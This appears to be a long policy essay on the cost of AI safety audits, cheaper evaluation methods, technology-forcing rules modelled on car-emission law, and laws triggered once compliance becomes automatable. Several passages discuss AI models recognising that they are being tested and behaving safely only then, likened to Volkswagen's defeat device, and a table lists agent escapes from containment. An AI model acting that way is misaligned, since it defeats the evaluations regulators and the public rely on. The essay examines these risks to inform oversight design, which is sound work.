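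CAISI's position is weaker still. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which received $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including at least $55 million for AI. Congress set aside "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the center could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). In April, a coalition that included safety groups and the Software and Information Industry Association asked Congress for more (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The association had opposed SB 1047, so an industry that resists legal duties may still support public spending on tests.

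### Audit duties in Illinois and California

Illinois avoids the limits of a public budget by making developers pay for audits. SB 315's audit requirement applies to every developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These developers must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

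The price of an audit will depend heavily on what it has to cover, and law firms describe this differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower wording, under which the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks. An auditor who only has to confirm that a company ran the tests it promised can rely mostly on documents and interviews, while one who repeats the tests has to pay for many of the steps above.

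Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a lenient auditor may win more business. The law requires auditors to screen for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but screening doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could adopt these measures without any advance in AI testing.

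California's two auditing laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor, but they could affect what audits cost. SB 813's credential could save a developer some of the work of checking an auditor's competence. AB 1405's registration rule could make audits more trustworthy, so that customers don't need to commission second opinions. But if few firms register, those that do can charge more.

### Audits, fines and deterrence

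The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty deters someone who cares only about money if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Cheaper audits raise that chance by letting a regulator check more companies on the same budget.

Suppose a regulator has $20 million a year for audits and developers release 40 models a year. At $2 million per audit, the regulator can check ten models, chosen at random, so each has a one in four chance of being audited. If a developer could save $50 million by skipping a required safeguard, and audits catch every violation, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter it, because a quarter of $200 million is $50 million. At $0.5 million per audit, the regulator can check all 40 models, and a fine just above $50 million is enough. If audits catch only half of violations, both fines must double.

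| | $2 million per audit | $0.5 million per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Releases audited | 10 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fine needed if audits catch every violation | Above $200 million | Above $50 million |
| Fine needed if audits catch half | Above $400 million | Above $100 million |

In this example, cheaper audits would not make California's SB 53 an effective deterrent, because its $1 million cap is far too low even if the regulator catches every violation. They would help much more in the EU, where the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of revenue for all but small companies. A fine above $200 million is possible only for companies with more than about $6.7 billion in revenue, but a fine above $50 million is possible for any with more than about $1.7 billion. With perfect audits, the lower price would therefore let the EU deter developers with revenues between those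 two amounts, which it could not do before.

Real companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, so the necessary fines are probably lower than those in the table. A regulator can also audit the most suspicious releases instead of choosing at random. Under a law like SB 315, which already requires an audit of every large developer, a lower price saves the developer money or allows a more thorough audit, but doesn't increase coverage.

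### Ways to make checking cheaper

Evaluators can cut computing costs by running fewer tasks or by ending runs early. On older benchmarks, where a model answers a question in one step, researchers used 100 to 200 times less computation and still ranked models in nearly the same order. The savings are much smaller for agents. Costs fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 when agents were tested only on tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops a run once it can predict with enough confidence whether the agent will succeed. This substantially reduced the number of steps while preserving success rates and rankings.

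Most of these methods aim to preserve the ranking of models, which is the right goal for a leaderboard but often not for a regulator, because a safety rule depends on whether a model can do something dangerous. The first model able to carry out a serious cyberattack will show this ability by passing tasks that nearly all earlier models failed, and a filter that keeps only tasks of medium difficulty removes those tasks.

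Automated reading of agents' records looks more promising, because it saves staff time. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, built a tool called Docent that uses language models to search large sets of records for patterns such as cheating or broken tools. If software read all of HAL's 21,730 runs and people checked 5 percent of them, at ten minutes each, the cost of human review would fall from about $540,000 to about $27,000. An evaluator who uses a smaller model to save money still has to show that it doesn't miss much. Grading a PaperBench submission, for example, costs $66 with a small model and about $830 with a larger one.

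AI might also write the tests. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) gives nine AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, three hours to build an evaluation, with $100 for their own computation and another $100 for testing it. It then compares the results with those from a simple sample of 120 public questions. This comparison is sensible because a new test is worth paying for only if it beats one that anyone can assemble from existing material. Human experts would still have to decide what counts as a dangerous capability.

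Sharing evaluation results could save a lot of money without any new technology. A developer may run a benchmark, a university may repeat part of it, an auditor may run it again and a journalist may pay for a fourth check. If all four ran PaperBench in full, they would spend $38,000 instead of the $9,500 needed for one run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that publishing full results in a common format for others to reuse would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. But an auditor can't just accept the audited company's results, and developers can train on a test that everyone shares, so auditors would need to rerun a random sample and keep some questions secret.

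Giving auditors access adds another expense, since developers worry that outsiders will leak their weights or training methods. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer chip, can let an auditor's software run on a model without giving the auditor a copy. It can also hide the auditor's questions from the developer. Once both sides trust such a system, they could reuse it for each new model instead of negotiating access again. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical test that needs no access to a model's internals. The regulator sets an acceptable failure rate, and the test estimates whether the system stays below it. Levy and Perl designed the test for random errors, such as a car failing to brake. It doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attack, which is the main concern for misuse of frontier models.

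Governments could also place evaluators inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who see daily operations and don't have to arrange a visit. If the hypothetical regulator placed two evaluators at each of ten AI developers, at $400,000 a year each including overhead, it would spend $8 million a year, or 40 percent of its budget. The evaluators could watch the company's own tests as they happened, which would reduce repeated testing and delays before release. But the evaluators might also come to see problems the way the company does. The nuclear commission limits this risk by moving its inspectors to a different site after several years.

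### Cheap tests that miss the danger

These savings are worthless if the cheaper test measures the wrong thing, and there is good evidence that some do. AISI tested models on cybersecurity tasks with different token limits per task. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it estimated that the best models could reliably do tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million, the estimate was about 14 hours. A regulator who relied on the 2.5-million-token test would have seriously underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

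Levy and Perl cite a study in which leading models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes in wording. An unsafe model could easily pass a short test that uses only one version of each request.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models records from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A deceptive model could use this ability to behave well only during tests, though the result doesn't prove that models change their behavior when they notice one. Cheap tests are probably easier to recognize, because realistic environments take more work to build.

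Defenders of cheap tests can reply that expensive tests share many of these faults, and that evaluators can measure how much a cheaper version misses. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets," the point past which more computation doesn't reveal that a model can do harder tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Evaluators can also build tests from records of real use, and these tests should be harder to distinguish from real use.

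A cheap test can deter violations without being as good as an expensive one. In the invented example, the $0.5 million audit covers four times as many releases as the $2 million one, so it deters more as long as it catches more than a quarter as many violations per audit. If the expensive audit catches 80 percent of violations, the cheap one has to catch more than 20 percent. This calculation gives all violations equal weight, but a deceptive model is both especially dangerous and especially likely to pass a cheap test.

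A regulator could instead use a cheap test to choose which releases get an expensive audit. Suppose it screens all 40 releases at $100,000 each, for $4 million, and spends the remaining $16 million on full audits of the eight most suspicious. If the screen places 80 percent of violators among those eight, and a full audit catches half of violations, a violator faces a 40 percent chance of getting caught, and a fine above $125 million is enough to deter it. Without the screen, the same budget would pay for ten random audits, and the fine would have to exceed $400 million. But if models recognize the screen and behave well during it, the screen does no better than choosing at random. The regulator then has only eight random audits and needs a fine above $500 million.

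## Setting the rule first to force cheaper technology

Premise 5 is that binding rules do better when researchers have already made safety methods cheap. A technology-forcing rule reverses that order. Legislators set a standard that companies cannot yet meet, as Gerard and Lave describe in *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), and hope the deadline will push companies to develop the technology at a bearable cost.

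Suppose a supplier could develop a safety device for $200 million and earn $20 on each one it sold. If only careful customers want the device, the supplier might sell 100,000 a year and earn $2 million, which is too little to justify the investment. If a rule requires the device on 10 million products a year, the supplier recovers its investment in the first year, and production on that scale usually lowers the price. But the supplier will invest only if it believes the government will keep to the deadline. If it sees only a one in four chance of that, its expected earnings for that year fall to about $50 million.

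On this view, a legislature that waits for costs to fall before setting a rule may delay the fall. In the early 1960s, California required exhaust controls on cars only after a minimum number of developers had shown that they could meet a set emissions level at reasonable cost, which gave carmakers a reason to develop the controls slowly. In 1964 the state approved devices from outside suppliers, and carmakers soon announced that they could meet the standard themselves, a year earlier than they had claimed they could. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them for colluding to keep clean technology off the market. They settled that year and accepted a ban on filing joint statements with emissions regulators, according to MIT OpenCourseWare.

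### The Clean Air Act of 1970

In December 1970 Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons from 1975 car models, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides from 1976 models. It based the limits on health and let carmakers choose how to meet them, whether by cleaning the exhaust, redesigning the engine or licensing someone else's invention. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reports a maximum fine of $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, which was more than most new cars cost.

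Car manufacturers said the limits were impossible to meet. Their trade association told a Senate subcommittee in 1970 that manufacturers would have to shut down, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. Hwang and Peak (2006), in *Innovation and Regulation in the Automobile Sector*, quote Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, predicting the loss of 800,000 jobs.

Congress had allowed the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable. Five manufacturers applied for a suspension in 1972, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, turned them down. He had data from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles that the law required the controls to last, so he relied on a forecast of how the systems would improve.

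In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent Ruckelshaus's refusal to delay the rules by a year back to him for reconsideration. The National Academy of Sciences had found that the technology was not yet available, and the judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. A year's delay would add little pollution, because the rules for 1974 models already cut hydrocarbons by 80 percent and carbon monoxide by 69 percent compared with uncontrolled cars.

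Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973 but used it to phase in the new technology. He set interim limits for California, about a tenth of the national car market, that he expected to require catalytic converters on every 1975 car sold there. A converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. He explained in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) that he feared putting converters on all cars at once would cause shortages and production stoppages.

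Elsewhere the interim limits were loose enough for most models to meet without a converter, but almost all carmakers installed converters in 1975. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, points out that carmakers save money by using the same parts across models, and that California was a large enough market to influence what they built for everyone. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA also required unleaded gasoline for these cars.

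The full limits took much longer. Congress postponed them again in 1977 and loosened the one for nitrogen oxides.

| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car, grams per mile | Original limit | Original model year | Model year when it applied nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for about a third of cars until 1983 |
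| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The deadlines slipped by 5, 6 and 18 years, but carmakers eventually met all three limits. It is hard to prove that the law caused this. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, counted 2,108 patents on car emission controls between 1968 and 1998. Patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s when Congress left the limits alone, and rose again as new limits approached in the 1990s. That timing fits the theory well, but the study found no significant link between emission patents and its direct measure of compliance cost.

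### Predicted and actual cost

Hwang and Peak compared forecasts with later estimates in a paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favored stricter rules.

| Standard | Forecast by industry and its allies | Government forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1975 federal limits | $2,130 to $2,770 | $1,609 | $875 to $1,350 |
| California's "ultra low" emission standard, midsize car | $1,347 to $2,799 | $312 | $336 |
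| 1996 federal limits | $432 | $150 | $88 |

The figures are per car, adjusted for inflation within each row. The first row makes the law look too good, because the later estimate is for 1981 models. By then carmakers had spent six more years developing the technology, and many of the cars had waivers. The industry may have been roughly right about the cost of meeting the limits in 1975. The second row is better evidence that the industry exaggerated.

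Hwang and Peak used Chen and colleagues' estimate of actual costs, but the two groups disagree about regulators' forecasts, which Chen and colleagues think were usually too low. Chen and colleagues also found that the cost per car rose until 1981 and then fell only slightly by 1994. The Clean Air Act made the technology available, but the technology's cost fell much less than supporters of technology forcing might expect.

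The American Prospect found a dozen comparisons of forecast and actual costs across several industries. Every forecast was too high, and all but one were at least double the actual cost. But researchers can only measure the actual cost of rules that took effect. The government probably withdrew or weakened any rule that turned out to be ruinously expensive, so it would not appear in such a list.

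### California's zero-emission mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they offered in the state zero-emission by 1998, rising to 10 percent by 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and although General Motors had just shown a promising prototype, the available batteries were heavy and gave a short range. An expert panel concluded in 1995 that better batteries would not be ready for 1998, and the next year the board dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. Carmakers sued, and a federal judge blocked the mandate in 2002. The board replaced it with a version carmakers could meet mostly with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars. General Motors took back the roughly 1,100 electric cars it had leased and crushed most of them.

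The mandate did have some effect. Lee and colleagues credit it with encouraging the development of hybrids. It also let carmakers that sold too few electric cars buy credits from those that sold more. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla earned about $68 million from these credits and reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million. Battery prices fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, though Chinese subsidies and demand from phones and laptops probably contributed more than California did.

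By 2024 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were zero-emission. The board had already set a target of 100 percent for 2035, with some room for plug-in hybrids. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission the rule needed, and California sued.

Both programs had targets that were easy to measure, so something else must explain the difference. Researchers at carmakers and chemical companies had worked on catalysts since the 1950s, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation report, while no battery in 1990 came close to matching a tank of gasoline. Catalyst makers such as Engelhard could expect large sales from the 1970 law, but no battery company had a comparable product to sell. California's board could also relax its own mandate, whereas the EPA could grant only a one-year delay before carmakers had to go to Congress. Gerard and Lave make a similar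 argument about airbags, which safety regulators could postpone themselves. Lee and colleagues reply that this explanation neglects how complex the technology was.

A technology-forcing rule therefore seems to need a measurable target, a plausible technical path, a penalty the government will really impose, and suppliers who gain from the rule. Two cases can't show that all four are necessary, but it is reasonable to look for them in AI.

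### What an AI rule could measure

Any equipped laboratory can run a car through a fixed driving cycle and weigh the pollutants in its exhaust. The result is only a proxy for harm. Johnson notes that nobody knew exactly how much nitrogen oxide was dangerous when Congress set the limits. An AI target could also be based on a proxy for the risk of catastrophe, as long as the proxy is something that reliably affects that risk.

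| Safety property | Possible target | How close it is to an emissions test | Existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Share of expert attacks that succeed within a fixed number of hours | Fairly close, but attackers invent new methods after the test | Classifiers that work well at low cost |
| Safeguards on open-weight models | Amount of further training needed to restore dangerous knowledge | Fairly close | Data filtering, tested on small models |
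| Containment of agents | Escapes from a standard test environment | Partial, since real systems differ from the test | Ordinary computer security, with known failures |
| Absence of hidden deception | None that experts agree on | Poor | No proven method |

Open-weight safeguards may be the best candidate for this approach. A hypothetical law could require that, from 2029, the largest open-weight models withstand further training on 10 billion tokens of biology text without regaining filtered knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens, so the law would require about 33 times as much, on far larger models. Regulators would have to vary the training text and method in their tests, because a thief or terrorist wouldn't use only the official ones.

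Very rare failures are harder to regulate this way. If failures occur randomly, a regulator needs about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than p. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 300,000 trials. The result holds only if the trials resemble real use.

Deception is the worst case, and it has happened in the car industry. Volkswagen installed software that fully controlled nitrogen oxide emissions only under test conditions, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. A deceptive AI model that recognizes tests could likewise behave safely only during them, even if its developer didn't intend this, and there would be no equivalent of exhaust to measure outside the laboratory.

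*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. This would let a regulator examine a company's security, staffing and testing together. It would also make technology forcing harder, because a company's overall conduct can't be reduced to a single number, as car emissions can to grams per mile.

### Technical path, penalty and suppliers

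Technology forcing suits methods that exist as prototypes but are still unreliable or expensive. Jailbreak classifiers have largely passed this stage, so a law requiring them would mostly spread a known method. Data filtering is at about the right stage. A deadline for proving that a highly capable model isn't deceptive would resemble the 1998 battery deadline, except that researchers don't yet know what such a proof would involve, whereas the battery engineers knew what they were trying to build.

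A short deadline can also favor the wrong method. The D.C. Circuit observed that Congress had hoped for new kinds of engine, but carmakers worked mainly on converters for their existing engine, in which they had invested billions of dollars. Honda was an exception, with an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter. AI developers under time pressure would probably add filters to their existing models instead of looking for safer ways to train new ones. Filters may be enough to prevent misuse, but they would do less to protect against a model with dangerous goals.

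The penalty has to be large enough to deter violations but not so severe that the government won't use it. In theory the EPA could have stopped production at any carmaker that missed the 1975 limits, but the D.C. Circuit thought the agency would never do so, because about one in seven American jobs depended on cars. Smaller penalties were more believable. The EPA later ordered Chrysler to recall 1975 cars that broke the interim limits, and the courts upheld the order, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980) records.

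Blocking an AI release is a more credible threat than closing a car factory, because an AI company that can't release its latest model can keep selling the previous one. A carmaker barred from selling its 1975 models would have had no new cars to sell. Anthropic voluntarily held back Claude Mythos Preview and kept selling its earlier models. A government that fears losing an AI race with China might still hesitate to block a release. SB 53's penalties, capped at $1 million, are too low to force companies to invest in any expensive technology.

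The court also worried that relaxing the limits at the last minute would penalize a company that had prepared for them. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors on converters, and the controls made cars perform worse. If the EPA gave in because General Motors wasn't ready, Ford would have paid for equipment that put it at a disadvantage. In 1977 Congress adopted a partial solution for heavy trucks. Manufacturers that missed a limit could keep selling if they paid a fee large enough to remove their advantage over those that complied. An AI law could similarly charge a developer that misses a target a share of its new model's revenue, at least where missing the target does not put the public in immediate danger.

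Suppliers matter partly because they give the regulator a second opinion. In 1972 the EPA subpoenaed catalyst makers, and their results covered 116 of the 500 test cars. Ruckelshaus complained that carmakers slowed progress by not working closely with suppliers. AI suppliers are in an even weaker position, because the leading developers build their own classifiers and an outside company can't easily improve a safeguard inside a model it isn't allowed to examine. A forcing rule for AI would probably need to give independent safety companies access to the models. Otherwise, regulators would have to rely on the developers' claims about what is possible.

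### Passing a rule when opposition is strongest

Opposition to a technology-forcing rule is strongest before it passes, when the technology is most expensive and no company has invested in it. The Senate still passed the Clean Air Act 73 to 0 in 1970. Millions of people had joined the first Earth Day that April, and President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely challenger in 1972, were competing for credit. Congress also made the vote easier by delaying the costs by more than four years and including the one-year suspension. An appointed board adopted California's 1990 mandate, so it needed no vote in the legislature.

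Congress passed the rule while the industry was predicting that it would have to shut down, which is evidence against a simple version of premise 3. But cost did influence when the limits took effect. Cheaper methods may do more to keep an ambitious rule in force than to get it passed.

Distant deadlines are less useful for AI than for cars. Ford needed 44 to 60 months for a major design change, so several years' notice was reasonable. AI companies release new models several times a year, and a safeguard required in 2031 might take effect after the danger has already appeared. A legislature could instead phase in the rule by type of risk, as Ruckelshaus did by state. It could start with biology, where safeguards are most advanced.

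A government could also build support before imposing a duty. Arbel proposes tax credits and government purchasing for safer AI, which impose no compliance costs and so should meet less resistance. Another option is to publish safety scores. *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) argues that public crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety turned car safety from a burden into a competitive advantage. Scores work best when the safety they measure protects the buyer, as it does with cars, and few customers would choose an AI model because it is harder for a stranger to misuse.

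### Acting too early or too late

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that some AI rules may demand technology that doesn't exist. For example, several proposals would require watermarking, which hides a signal in AI output so that others can identify it as AI-generated, but experts dispute whether this can work reliably for text. They also note that experts disagree on what standards AI should meet to count as trustworthy. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that traditional regulation can do much about development at the global frontier, though he considers rules for domestic uses of AI broadly feasible.

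Others think waiting is the greater risk. Carvão (2024), in *The Dual Imperative*, argues that containing catastrophic risks will take new inventions, and that companies won't have enough incentive to produce them without regulation. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that competition is already weakening companies' voluntary commitments, and that an outside body needs the authority to block a release.

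People who agree about the danger can still disagree about setting a rule early, because they expect different results from the technology it would produce. Suppose, using invented figures, that setting a rule two years earlier brings a working safeguard forward by two years, and that the safeguard removes half of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The earlier rule is then worth $1 billion, and it is a good investment if it wastes less than that on a badly chosen standard. If the safeguard removes only a twentieth of the danger, the earlier rule is worth $100 million.

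The D.C. Circuit could accept a year's delay in 1973 because existing controls already removed most of the pollution. Few people would say that AI safeguards are as effective against the most serious risks, so delay would probably do more harm now. But Ruckelshaus also had a device that came close to meeting the standard and a reliable way to test it.

Catalytic converters were expensive and unproven when Congress acted, so the history of cars gives little reason to wait until a method is cheap. It gives more reason to wait until a prototype and a test exist, and researchers can supply both long before the method is affordable. They have started this work for open-weight safeguards, and a deadline could speed up the rest. A deadline today for deception would more likely produce models that pass the test than models that are safe.

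## Laws that take effect once compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that a legislature pass a safety law now but have it take effect only when an official finds that AI tools can do the compliance work below a set price. They call this condition an automatability trigger. A technology-forcing rule, by contrast, sets a deadline and leaves companies to find an affordable way to meet it.

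O'Keefe worries that governments will act too late to prevent a catastrophe, while Frazier worries that early rules will push AI development in a bad direction and protect the companies that already lead it. In *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a podcast in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein questioned them both, O'Keefe described the trigger as a trade between these positions in which both sides agree to regulate, but not yet.

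### Work that AI could take over

O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal depends on what they call automated compliance, the prediction that AI systems will do more and more of the work that regulation requires. They expect AI agents to run evaluations, red-team other models, track changes in the law, turn new requirements into company procedures, watch for safety incidents, file reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. O'Keefe thinks AI could do some of this today if companies put a little effort into setting it up.

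People would still have to guard data centers and do any red-teaming that a law reserves for humans. Software can't shorten a fixed waiting period either, although O'Keefe suggested that evaluators with AI tools might learn in three months what now takes six. Companies would benefit from that only if the legislature shortened the period. In a shorter article for Lawfare, the two add that opportunity costs may also be hard to reduce through automation.

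They would also like regulators to use AI. O'Keefe guesses that a company now waits months for a regulator's guidance on an unclear rule, and thinks an AI system at the regulator might answer in seconds. Faster guidance could save more money than automating paperwork, because delay can cost a developer more than testing does. But companies would have to trust the system with confidential documents, and the regulator would have to stand by its answers.

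*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* makes the stronger claim that traditional methods won't allow AI systems to comply quickly enough or on a large enough scale. It also acknowledges that researchers haven't yet specified exactly how software would achieve compliance. For now, an automatability trigger would depend on developing tools that mostly don't exist.

### The sample clause

O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate the idea with a bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain models without authorization. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and that substantially help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology. Help is substantial if it raises that person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent, or cuts the cost by 50 percent, compared with having only the internet.

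Human experts now do much of the work of measuring this kind of help, which a small company may not be able to afford. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could do the following:

- decide whether the bill covers a given model;
- wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of safe models, and miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones;
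- serve every regulated company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produce a summary that a person can easily review.

All the numbers are placeholders for legislators to change. To illustrate their effect, suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 5 of them dangerous. The tool may flag 1 percent of the 995 safe models, or about 10, and will probably flag all 5 dangerous ones. About two in three flags would be wrong, even though the tool classifies 99 percent of models correctly. Testing all 1,000 would cost up to $10 million.

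This is acceptable if people check the flagged models before anyone blocks a release. In the podcast, O'Keefe used a hypothetical price of $1 million for one evaluation today. At that price, checking 15 flagged models would cost $15 million and bring the total to $25 million. Evaluating all 1,000 models by current methods would cost $1 billion.

Missed models are a more serious problem than false alarms because developers can't recall weights after publishing them. With a 1 percent miss rate, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of the 5 dangerous models gets through. A legislature might reasonably accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

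It would also be hard to show that a tool meets the standard. To be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 percent, the Secretary would need to see the tool catch about 300 dangerous models without a miss, but only 5 exist in this example. Researchers could create more by training models on dangerous material, but that is risky, and the results might not resemble the models developers release. Someone would also have to establish that each test model was dangerous. The most convincing way is a trial with human volunteers, the expensive method the tool is meant to replace.

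### The case for a trigger

The main attraction of these laws is that they limit what each company pays. A threshold based on computing power or revenue exempts small developers but doesn't limit the cost to those it covers. Under the sample clause, even the smallest covered developer, with $10 million in training costs, would pay at most $10,000 for an evaluation, or 0.1 percent of its training costs. At O'Keefe's figure of $1 million, it would pay 10 percent.

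The limit applies only to the price of the test, so it doesn't cover a delayed release or the income that a developer loses if it can't publish its weights. An automated test that takes hours instead of weeks might reduce the delay as well.

With a trigger, software companies also know that they will have customers if they build the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that this would bring compliance costs down sooner. Investors could rely much less on a legislature's promise to reconsider the matter later. O'Keefe thinks such promises usually end with no law being passed.

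A law with a trigger would also address the charge that a rule is premature, which is probably the design's greatest political advantage. The law would take effect only once a test met a published standard, so it would answer the complaint about SB 1047 that there were no agreed safety tests.

Conditions of this kind aren't new. Frazier compared the trigger to sunrise clauses, which postpone a law until some event happens. For example, a legislature might delay a privacy law until the agency enforcing it has hired enough staff.

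### Danger before the tool

If AI systems become able to help create pathogens before anyone can test for that ability cheaply, the law will be inactive when the public needs it. O'Keefe and Frazier concede this, and say that whether a trigger is wise depends on whether legislators fear acting too soon more than acting too late. O'Keefe added that such a trigger makes most sense where no catastrophe is likely before compliance becomes cheap.

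Biology may not meet that condition. Fable 5 already needs safeguards against biological misuse. Its weights are not public, but O'Keefe himself thinks open models are "not too far behind the frontier." An automated evaluator may also need much of the same biological knowledge as the models it tests. If so, the evaluator is unlikely to be available long before the danger arises.

Rozenshtein asked why legislators shouldn't just set a date two or three years away, as regulators have done with car emissions, and leave companies to work out how to comply. Frazier accepted that a trigger favors delay, but expected these tools fairly soon. He then suggested a variation not in the paper: the law would take effect after a fixed period, such as 18 months or three years, even if nobody had built the tool. This would protect the public better, but it would weaken the promise of low costs, because a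 company might have to pay for the expensive kind of evaluation at the deadline.

### Who certifies the tool, and who builds it

The sample clause leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce's "reasonable discretion" and sets no date for making it. A Secretary who disliked the law could keep it from taking effect by never finding a tool good enough. This is a realistic concern, given that the White House has fought a state bill as modest as Utah's. O'Keefe expects companies might also challenge a positive finding in court, which could add months or years. He and Frazier concede that officials would find it hard to measure how much a tool saves, and harder to predict how much regulated companies would save by using it. O'Keefe doesn't think Congress should copy the sample language into a bill yet.

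Rozenshtein also asked why AI companies would build a tool whose completion brings a law into force. O'Keefe answered that antitrust law would probably prohibit them from agreeing to hold it back, and that outside firms would likely build it using existing models, including open ones if necessary. Frazier thought government contracts would attract someone to build it.

These answers are only partly convincing. Developers could slow the tool without a secret agreement, because each can decide separately not to help. An outside firm testing for biological dangers would also run into safeguards like those on Fable 5, unless the developer gave the firm special access. O'Keefe and Frazier do propose early access to restricted models for companies that work on automated compliance.

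Another problem is that the price cap limits what the builder can earn. In 2023, $10 million paid for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and the median forecast is that 165 public models will exceed that amount of training compute by the end of 2028. If each needed one evaluation at $10,000, the builder would earn $1.65 million. That might not pay for one large trial with human volunteers, let alone for developing a reliable tool. Repeat tests of updated models would bring in more, but a government that wanted the tool would probably have to help pay for it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidized computing power and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product before it exists.

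Frazier's fixed deadline would help here too. If the law takes effect on a known date whether or not the tool is ready, a company that delays the tool only makes its own compliance more expensive.

### Passing the test without being safe

A company might also learn to get a passing result from the tool without making its model any safer. When Rozenshtein raised this possibility, Frazier replied that companies would have little reason to change their behavior, because the software would just do paperwork in the background. That is a good answer for transparency reports, but not for the sample clause, where whether a developer may freely export its model depends on the result.

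Suppose a developer makes 100 slightly different versions of a dangerous model and pays $1 million to have them all tested. If the tool misses 1 percent of dangerous models and its errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one version passes. Similar models would probably get similar results, so the real chance is likely to be lower, but the law should still limit repeat tests.

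The paper also suggests rewarding companies that use approved tools. These companies might face fewer inspections, or courts might presume that they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. Such rewards would give companies more reason to game the tools. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the rewards to any company that did so, but regulators would first have to detect the deception.

Finally, a company may object to what a law requires, however little compliance costs. A developer whose business is giving models away would oppose an export ban even if the test were free. O'Keefe accepts this but hopes cheap compliance would at least let people argue directly about whether a rule is worth having.

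### Europe's attempt at a similar link

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something close to a trigger for the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" AI. The duties would begin a set time after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were available. They cover systems used in hiring, education and biometrics, as well as AI built into regulated products. Separate duties for general-purpose models already applied. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explained that the standards meant to help companies comply were late, and that starting without them could significantly increase costs.

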